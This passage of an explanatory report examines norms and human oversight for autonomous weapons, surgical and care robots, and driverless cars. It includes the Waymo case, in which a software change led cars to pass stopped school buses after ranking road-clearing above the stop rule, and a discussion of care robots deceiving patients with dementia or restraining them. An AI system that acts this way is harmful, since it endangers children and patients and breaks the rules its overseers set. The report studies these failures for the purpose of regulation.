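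Someone writing a specification can use the elements as a checklist of subjects to cover, but they do not determine how much human involvement a particular drone needs.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, a figure Anews attributes to the ICRC. More than 95 states supported a treaty at the conference, a figure Anews attributes to Stop Killer Robots. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument.

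The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The conference president said the group's work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

Supporters of binding rules disagree about what the rules should be. The European Union favours a two-tier approach, banning systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. The ICRC would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Austria said in September that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing.

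Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey says the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. China supports developing rules within the convention, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that could win broad support.

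The convention works by consensus, so a single state could still block a binding protocol in 2028. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as another possible place to negotiate one.

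## Norms for healthcare robots

Patients usually have a say in what a healthcare robot does to them, unlike the people whom most norms for armed drones protect. A patient's consent can make the difference between treatment and assault, even when the robot's movements are the same. A healthcare robot therefore needs norms about what the patient has agreed to, as well as norms about harm.

These norms differ between surgical robots and care robots. A surgical robot works for minutes or hours on a patient who has agreed to a particular operation, with a surgeon present. A care robot may spend years in someone's home or on a ward, often with no professional nearby. The person it looks after may also give it orders, and if she changes her mind or becomes confused, there may be nobody else to notice.

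### Norms in the operating theatre

The surgeon has the duty to obtain informed consent. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

Surgeons who use an autonomous robot have more to explain to their patients. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, suggest that patients may need to know when the surgeon can override the robot and how its results compare with those of conventional surgery. When a robot is new, reliable statistics on its behavior do not yet exist, so a patient's view of the risk may depend heavily on who can stop it. A surgeon who cannot answer a patient's questions may bring in an engineer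 who can.

A patient under general anaesthetic cannot withdraw her consent, but many patients stay awake. Robotic hair transplants, for example, are usually done under local anaesthetic. If the patient says "stop", the surgeon has to respond, and the robot must be able to halt without leaving an instrument where it could do damage. In the middle of a cut, the safest response may be to finish a stitch or close a vessel before stopping.

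During the operation, the surgeon must meet the professional standard of care. English courts traditionally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did. The robot must let her meet that standard, so one that stitches well but hides a bleeding vessel from her view would fail this requirement.

Privacy and dignity also matter while the patient is asleep. Ficuciello and colleagues point out that engineers who come into the operating theatre must keep what they see confidential. Remotely operated robots also record the surgeon's movements as a by-product. A patient's consent to an operation does not include consent for a company to use the recording to train its next robot.

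### Six levels of autonomy

How much the surgeon has to do depends on what the robot does by itself. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for cars. Ficuciello and colleagues then worked out what a surgeon must do at each of the first four levels to keep meaningful human control.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
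|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows her hand movements, perhaps scaled down or steadied | See whether the result matches her intention and correct it |
| 1: assistance | Guides or limits an instrument that she controls continuously | Override the robot's corrections, with enough time and information to judge them |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task she has chosen, such as a row of stitches | Monitor the task without touching the controls and take over promptly |
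| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries out the one she selects or approves | Understand the reasons for each strategy, compare them and decide in time |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | No duties set, because such robots seemed too remote |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human | No duties set, for the same reason |

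Surgical robots at the same level of autonomy can need very different amounts of supervision. Ficuciello and colleagues assign level 2 to both ROBODOC, which mills bone for hip implants, and STAR, which has stitched the intestines of anaesthetised pigs. Bone keeps its shape, so ROBODOC can measure it beforehand and predict what will happen. An intestine moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising STAR has to check more often and judge how well the robot adapts.

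At level 1, a surgeon who marks the boundaries that the instrument may not cross knows where they are, but if the robot has learned to draw them, she must also watch for mistakes in them.

These duties help settle who is to blame after harm occurs. A surgeon may be responsible for harm that proper supervision would have prevented. If she did everything her role required, she can deny responsibility, and attention may turn to the manufacturer or the hospital. This works only if the hospital told her beforehand what her role was and gave her the training and time to perform it.

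#### When control and benefit conflict

Microsurgery involves joining vessels so small that only a few experts can do it by hand. A robot that could do it might let less experienced surgeons treat many more patients. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, these surgeons cannot supervise it properly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could solve this, but do not answer the question.

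Emergencies create a sharper conflict between human control and medical benefit. When an aneurysm bursts, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest a new autonomy level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot could plan and carry out a narrow emergency task without anyone's permission. No such robot existed when they wrote. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) return to the possible tension between control and benefit in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*.

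They present this as a case for giving up meaningful human control. But on the tracking and tracing account, people may still have control even though no surgeon can intervene, if the hospital has decided which emergencies qualify, the robot responds to the facts that matter in them, and someone understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. The patient's consent is harder to secure, since someone with a burst aneurysm can rarely discuss the use of a robot.

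#### One kind of robot at three levels

The levels of autonomy are imprecise enough that papers classify similar bone-milling robots differently. Ficuciello and colleagues put one at level 2. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put another at level 3 because it also designs a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* classes robotic bone milling as level 4, along with laser eye surgery. In all three bone-milling cases, a surgeon supervises while the machine removes bone according to a plan.

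A norm that applies "from level 3 upwards" could therefore cover a robot under one classification but not another. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This is a better basis for a specification, which can then attach a duty to each function and name who performs it. For a bone mill, the robot might generate and execute the plan while the surgeon selects it and monitors the milling.

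### The robots that surgeons use now

Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated 42 at level 1 because these only assisted a surgeon. Four could perform a task automatically (level 2), and three could generate a strategy for the individual patient (level 3). Those three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None of the 49 robots reached level 4.

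Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three of the most autonomous ones. Three manufacturers advertised machine learning features that the FDA's summary documents did not mention. A surgeon who reads only the official summary might then not know that part of the robot's behaviour was learned, which would make that behaviour harder to supervise or explain to a patient.

#### Eight gallbladders

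Research robots can do more. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot to perform one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body. They used gallbladders from dead pigs.

In *SRT-H* (2025), a high-level model looks at the scene and issues an instruction in words, and a low-level model turns the instruction into movements. If something goes wrong, the high-level model can issue a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". In a video on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the high-level model redirects it to one. The researchers also want people to be able to correct the robot by speaking to it.

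*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training data with more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. Two research assistants, who were not clinicians but were trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations by remote control. The demonstrations cover the 17 tasks that make up this stage of the surgery and include recoveries from bad starting positions. Recovery matters because errors accumulate. If a robot succeeded at each task 99 per cent of the time and could not recover from failures, it would complete all 17 only about 84 per cent of the time.

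The robot completed the stage on all eight gallbladders in the test without human help. According to Electronics360, it took longer than a surgeon but achieved comparable results. Eight successes are too few to establish that it is safe, because a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The conditions were also easier than in a hospital. The tissue did not breathe or bleed, although the robot coped when the researchers added red dye. For the training data, people had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes, and they excluded about 10 per cent of specimens because of abnormal anatomy. The standard of care may require a surgeon to stop and reconsider when the anatomy is unusual, and a robot trained without such cases may fail to do so.

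#### Four live rabbits

In Seoul, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) have since tested a learned system on living animals, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits. It then operated on four others, cutting with an electric current.

The robot completed three of the four operations, controlling each for less than 35 seconds. In the fourth, safety software stopped an arm that was in a bad position at the handover, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

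The robot could carry out the movements, but a surgeon supervised throughout and could take over at any moment. The surgeon also had to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached, because the software meant to recognise the stages matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 per cent of the time.

The design shows how engineers can turn "avoid burning the patient" into checks. The robot could switch on the current only if the model gave a strong enough signal twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the equipment was armed and the operator's safety switch was engaged. People control the last two conditions, while the others concern the robot's behaviour.

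Before the animal trials, Yee and colleagues compared designs in a simulator and counted how often each one strained the opening through which the instruments enter the body. Because a robot that does nothing never strains it, they also looked for designs that reached the appendix, lifted it and closed the jaws on the tissue. The design they chose did all this without straining the opening in 81 per cent of trials, against 44 per cent for a more cautious design, but it strained the opening in 19 per cent of trials, against 6 per cent. With only 16 trials per design, this second difference could easily be chance, and the chosen design never strained the opening in the live animals. Still, whoever selects a design in this way is deciding how much risk to accept in order to treat the patient.

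### Norms in homes and wards

A care robot cannot rely on a consent form that somebody signed when it arrived, because the patient may welcome help with dressing on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. She may also be able to decide what to wear but not whether to stop taking her heart medicine. The test in England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Act, adults are presumed able to decide until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise choice is not proof that they cannot.

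A healthcare robot should ask before it touches a patient, recognise a refusal in words or gestures, and stop. When there is real doubt about the patient's capacity to consent, a carer or clinician has to assess it, because a robot making that assessment by itself could treat every refusal as a sign of confusion.

#### Refusing medicine

A healthcare robot may still have duties after a patient refuses medicine. *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article by philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and computer scientist Michael Anderson, describes a small robot they programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. The robot had to balance benefiting the patient, preventing harm and respecting their autonomy. It used information from a clinician about how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. It could accept a refusal, remind the patient again later, or notify a supervisor when the likely harm became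 serious enough.

If a patient misses a vitamin tablet, the robot might remind her once more, whereas if she misses a dose of insulin, it might call someone. The robot never forces her to take anything. But notifying someone can also put pressure on her, so she should know beforehand whom the robot will tell and when.

#### Privacy, dignity and deception

Privacy is harder to protect at home than in an operating theatre because the robot is always there and relatives may want to watch through its camera. A daughter who pays for her mother's robot still needs her mother's consent to access the camera when her mother can decide for herself. EU data protection law also gives special protection to health data, which the camera may record whenever the patient stumbles or takes a tablet.

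In their 2012 article *Granny and the Robots*, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey worry that robots could make old people feel more like objects that others move around. Designing a robot to tell the patient before it lifts her, wait for her answer and keep her covered may partly reduce this feeling. But these measures don't replace the human company she loses if her carers stop coming because the robot does the lifting.

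Robots can also deceive people. Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people who benefit from robot pets generally do so by deluding themselves about what the pets are. One can reply that many people enjoy a robotic seal while knowing that it is a machine, as they might enjoy a novel.

This reply is weaker for someone with dementia who believes the seal is alive. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but she may forget the explanation within minutes. At a minimum, the robot should not claim to be alive or to love her. The family and carers should decide whether the comfort it gives her justifies letting her go on believing it is alive.

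### Stopping a patient who is about to fall

A man recovering from a hip operation gets up at night without his walking frame. The robot beside him calculates that he is likely to fall, and it is strong enough to hold him in his chair. The duty to protect him from harm requires the robot to act, but the norm against unjustified restraint forbids it to hold him.

Under the Mental Capacity Act, restricting someone's freedom of movement counts as restraint even if he does not resist. If the man can decide for himself, he may risk walking, and holding him against his will would normally be unlawful. If he cannot, a carer may restrain him only if she acts in his best interests, reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and keeps it proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. In American nursing homes, federal rules forbid physical restraints for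 discipline or convenience. When a medical symptom requires one, staff must use the least restrictive option for the shortest time.

A prediction from the robot is a poor substitute for that reasonable belief. Suppose the man gets up 20 times a day and would fall once in 100 days, or once in 2,000 attempts. A detector predicts 95 per cent of falls and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe attempts. Over the 100 days, a robot that acted on every alarm would hold him back about 40 times when he was safe and about once when he was going to fall. These figures are invented, but any detector of rare events has the same problem.

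The conflict is easier to handle if the designer treats stopping him from standing up and catching him when he falls as separate actions. When he starts to rise, the robot can switch on the light, bring his frame, offer an arm and call a nurse, none of which restricts him. If he then loses his balance, the robot can support him, because he almost certainly does not want to hit the floor. He can also say beforehand whether he wants to be caught, which would remove most of the remaining conflict, but his agreement would not allow the robot to keep him in a chair.

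If a patient shouts "let go" while a robot is holding him up, the robot should lower him safely before releasing him, just as a surgical robot may have to make an instrument safe before it stops. But the specification has to limit this delay, or the robot could hold him all night on the grounds that it was making him safe.

The law may still allow carers to restrain some patients. The decision should come from a person who knows the patient, has considered alternatives and will review it. A robot that follows this person's instructions perfectly might still not be under human control six weeks later, if the patient has recovered and nobody is responsible for changing the instructions.

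### Device law and human oversight

In the European Union, the law that applies depends largely on what the maker sells the robot to do. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a robot intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease is a medical device. A robot that only carries tea and clean towels generally falls under machinery law instead, even if it has the same arms and cameras. A new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027.

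The benefits of a medical device must outweigh its risks, and an independent body must assess all but the lowest-risk kinds. A treatment device belongs to the highest risk class if it includes a diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. A robot that detected a bleed and treated it without waiting for a surgeon could fall into that class.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

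Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remember that they may trust its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
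- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs independent assessment. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 August 2028 for products that EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so a maker should check the current text.

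Article 14 closely resembles the informed-use definitions of control. It suits an operating theatre, where a trained person is already watching, better than a ward at night, where one nurse may be responsible for six robots and thirty patients. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which ought to rule out making the nurse responsible for oversight without giving her enough time to do it. In a private home, it is much less clear who would oversee the robot.

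#### American practice and technical standards

In the United States, the FDA reviews devices but does not regulate the practice of medicine. Yang and colleagues note that a robot at level 5 autonomy, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, so this division would no longer hold. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot and the medical profession could license it, as the profession does human surgeons.

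For now, the FDA treats surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Of the 49 that Lee and colleagues reviewed, it cleared 44 through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five had no suitable predecessor and went through the De Novo process. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes leads to a much more complex device. They also say that the current system manages risk by putting the burden on surgeons to review and choose the automated actions, and they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

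Software that changes after approval raises a related problem. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how makers of AI-enabled devices can seek advance approval for specified changes and the tests that must accompany them. This approval allows those updates, but it does not cover other changes that result from a robot's learning in a patient's home.

Technical standards cover the physical dangers in more detail. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots for rehabilitation. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, including mobile servants and machines that help people move. These standards help engineers limit the force of an arm or design a safe stop, but they do not determine whether the patient agreed to the robot's use. The British standard BS 8611 goes further by treating deception and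 loss of privacy as ethical hazards that designers should assess.

### Whether rules can capture good care

A robot could satisfy all these norms and still look after someone badly. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe explains why in her 2013 article *Designing Robots for Care*, drawing on care ethics, a tradition that starts from relationships between people who depend on one another. Joan Tronto, one of its leading writers, identifies four qualities of good care: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the other person receives the care.

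Van Wynsberghe applies these to lifting a patient out of bed. A nurse who lifts a patient also looks at her face, talks to her and may notice a new bruise. An autonomous robot could lift the patient without hurting either person's back, but it could also remove this contact between them. A powered suit worn by the nurse would make lifting easier and keep her with the patient. Limits on speed and force would not distinguish between the two machines, even though the patient's day would be very different with each.

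This is an objection to choosing norms without studying the care people already give. It is also a deeper objection to relying on rules, because attentiveness includes noticing needs that nobody thought to list. For example, a carer may notice that a patient who says she is fine has stopped watering her plants.

People who write rules for robots can answer much of this. Townsend and colleagues involve carers and patients in drafting, include empathy among the norms and expect to revise the rules. Hospitals also have rules for human carers, partly because even attentive carers can be careless or domineering. The specification can also include some of what van Wynsberghe wants as duties on the hospital, such as having a nurse present whenever the robot lifts a frightened patient.

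Their answer works better for preventing harmful acts than for fostering good relationships. A rule can stop a robot from holding a man in his chair or require a nurse to come to his bedside, but it cannot make her interested in him. A hospital that buys lifting robots so it can employ fewer nurses may meet every requirement for the robots and still leave its patients with nobody who would notice the plants.

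## Norms for driverless vehicles

Driverless cars share the road with cyclists and pedestrians who never agreed to their presence and who, unlike most patients with a care robot, cannot tell the machine what they want. These people rely on every vehicle following the same public rules. Legislators wrote those rules for a human driver who carries a licence, talks to the police and fears a fine, so each legal system now has to decide who takes that driver's place.

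### From speed limits to courtesy

Many traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights, are precise enough that a car's own instruments can usually show whether it complied.

Other norms are open standards, which do not specify a speed or a distance. In Britain, a person drives without due care if her driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Germany's road traffic regulations begin with a duty of constant caution and mutual consideration.

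A driver must also stop after a crash and give her details, and she must follow a police officer's signal even when it conflicts with a green light. A driverless vehicle can stop itself, but its operator has to supply the details and send help.

Even stopping a driverless car requires care. Clearing the lane after a crash is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

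Traffic codes also leave out much decent behaviour. A car may lawfully close every gap so that nobody can join from a side road, or leave a nervous cyclist only the minimum space when passing. The codes do not specify how to distribute risk when a car has to pass between two other road users.

### Why due care is hard to program

On German motorways, a lorry of more than 3.5 tonnes travelling faster than 50 km/h must keep at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If *v* is the lorry's speed and *g* is the gap, the rule becomes a simple condition:

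- If *v* > 50 km/h, then *g* ≥ 50 m.

A speedometer and a radar are enough to check it.

Due care has no such numbers. One part of it appears in Britain's Highway Code, which advises drivers to go no faster than lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. An engineer could write this as:

- *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

Here *t* is the time before the brakes act, *b* is how hard the car can brake, and *d* is the clear distance ahead. A car that reacts in half a second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and has 12 metres of clear street ahead may drive at up to 34 km/h. If rain cuts its braking to 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 29 km/h.

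It is hard to define what counts as clear, because a child could run out from behind a parked van three metres ahead. If the car treats the van as the end of the clear distance, it must slow to 13 km/h even on a dry road, and on a street lined with parked vehicles it would have to drive that slowly the whole way. A careful driver does not slow down this much on an empty street at midnight, but she may when a ball rolls into the road or a school is about to let out. To program her standard, someone has to specify which hidden dangers the car must slow down for and how likely they must be.

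Engineers and regulators have fixed some of these assumptions. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, which Mobileye published in 2017, uses stated limits on how hard each vehicle might brake or accelerate to calculate safe distances. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful driver who needs 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. Fixed assumptions are workable on a motorway, where few kinds of surprise are likely, but a residential street has many more, and there is no agreed list of them.

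### Who takes the driver's place

American policy has treated human control of cars and weapons very differently. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) contrast the Pentagon, which requires human judgement over the use of force, with a federal transport policy that no longer assumed a human driver. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from having good reason to trust its performance. Rules for driverless cars rely mostly on indirect control, but they differ on who is accountable.

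| Rules | Who answers for the driving | Standard | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The company that obtained authorisation, or a licensed operator when nobody aboard is in charge | Safe and legal driving, equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in 2024; safety principles still in draft at the consultation stage |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, its technical supervisor and its manufacturer, each for separate duties | Compliance with traffic law without a driver, within an approved area | In force since July 2021 |
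| California | The manufacturer that holds the permit | Traffic law and the conditions of the permit | Police notices since July; freeway ban on driverless Waymos since 11 November |
| United Nations | The manufacturer, for proving safety; national law decides liability | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Adopted in June; the regulation should take effect in early 2027 |

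#### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A person aboard who can take over, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but still has other duties, such as making sure it is insured.

The Act requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, responding safely to the emergency services and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design. Consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

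Choosing "careful and competent" drivers as the benchmark took several years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered asking that vehicles be as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, which lowers that standard. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it, some of whom wanted a more ambitious one.

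The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to yield statistically meaningful results, collision rates vary between kinds of road, and crash figures are available only once a vehicle is in use. Examiners will therefore assess how each vehicle drives. The government expects that if each one drives like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This isn't guaranteed, because a car could behave well in every test and still have a fault that appears once in a million journeys. The Act also requires an annual review of the fleet's performance, which has to catch such faults.

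#### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act assigns duties to the vehicle's keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer instead of designating a substitute driver. The keeper, usually the firm that runs the vehicle, must maintain it and ensure that somebody acts as technical supervisor. The supervisor is a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres remotely but need not watch it continuously. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, and the authorities approve the area where it operates.

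The Act also requires the vehicle to enter a state of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. This typically means stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. The vehicle proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends her data about the scene, and she decides whether to approve one. The law thus has a person make the kind of judgement that a ranking of norms would leave to software. How well she judges depends on what she can see and how much time she has.

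#### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can use as a basis for their own rules.

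Both rely on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single pass mark. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety and report on the vehicle's performance in use. A safety case can cover dangers that no standard test includes, but the manufacturer writes it, so its reliability depends heavily on how well the approving authority can find its gaps. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

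#### California

California concentrates on what happens after a violation. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an apparent violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that the department wanted to close a "gap in how moving violations are handled for autonomous vehicles".

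According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave a notice of noncompliance where the car keeps its registration papers or give it to a company representative. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The notice is not itself a fine. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must put right, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company fails to do so (The Washington Times, 2026).

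Restricting a permit can change how a whole fleet behaves, which an ordinary fine might not. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from all state freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action after similar incidents in May. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reports that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere, and that California's ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

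### The Waymo school-bus case

Texas has a very precise traffic law on school buses. When a bus stops for students and shows its visual signal, drivers approaching from either direction must stop, unless they are on the far side of a divided road. Drivers who must stop may not go on until the bus moves off, its driver waves them through or the signal ends. In 2025, Texas treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so the duty to stop fell on Waymo.

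The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first looked into the problem because of an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

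#### Nineteen violations

The Austin Independent School District was collecting its own evidence from cameras on its buses. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

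Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. The district could not compel the company to stop because Texas forbids its political subdivisions to regulate automated vehicles, as the City of Austin explains on its website.

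#### Two norms in conflict

Waymo explained the cause of its 10 December recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus and drove on to clear the road.

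The Waymo car put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Getting out of the way is a reasonable norm, but the much stronger norm of staying stopped for the bus should have overridden it. Waymo corrected the order of priority in an update, which it installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

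FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 violations took place by 14 November, so the five later ones happened while the update was still reaching the fleet. Those five show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but not that the finished update had failed.

#### After the recall

Evidence soon emerged that the finished update had not solved the problem. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district's police chief said that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute. Waymo still claimed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That month the district lent seven buses and a car park for tests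 with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account of one violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

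The cause of this incident was quite different from the fault behind the recall. The car waited and sent a question to a remote assistant, who gave it a wrong answer. The assistant's involvement made the outcome worse, because without an answer the car might have kept waiting. It would be better to let remote assistants tell a car to stop for a bus, but not let them cancel a stop while the car's sensors still detect flashing lights.

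In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not found that the remedy was inadequate, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

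Waymo could have kept its cars off the road at school-run times while it investigated. It would have lost some business, but it would not have needed to find the fault first. Narrowing the operating domain (the places, times and conditions in which the cars may drive) is often the quickest way to stop a violation that engineers do not yet understand.

### Breaking rules as human drivers do

In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A driverless car that copied the traffic around it would have passed the bus too. But a car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes block a road for hours, so designers need to know which violations are acceptable.

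Crossing a solid white line is sometimes lawful because the rule has an exception. The Highway Code allows a British driver to cross the line, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A driverless car in Britain could therefore lawfully pass the stopped lorry in the rulebook example. A maker should program the exception as part of the rule, including its limits, so that the car does not cross the line to overtake a cyclist moving at 15 mph.

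The rules for making way for an ambulance differ between countries. British drivers must still obey traffic signs when they let one through, so they may be penalised for crossing a red light to do so. In Germany, drivers must clear the way immediately for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren, and the law generally excuses someone who edges carefully over the stop line to do so. A driverless car would therefore need a different rule in each country. The British draft principles require designers to take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate.

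#### Keeping pace with traffic

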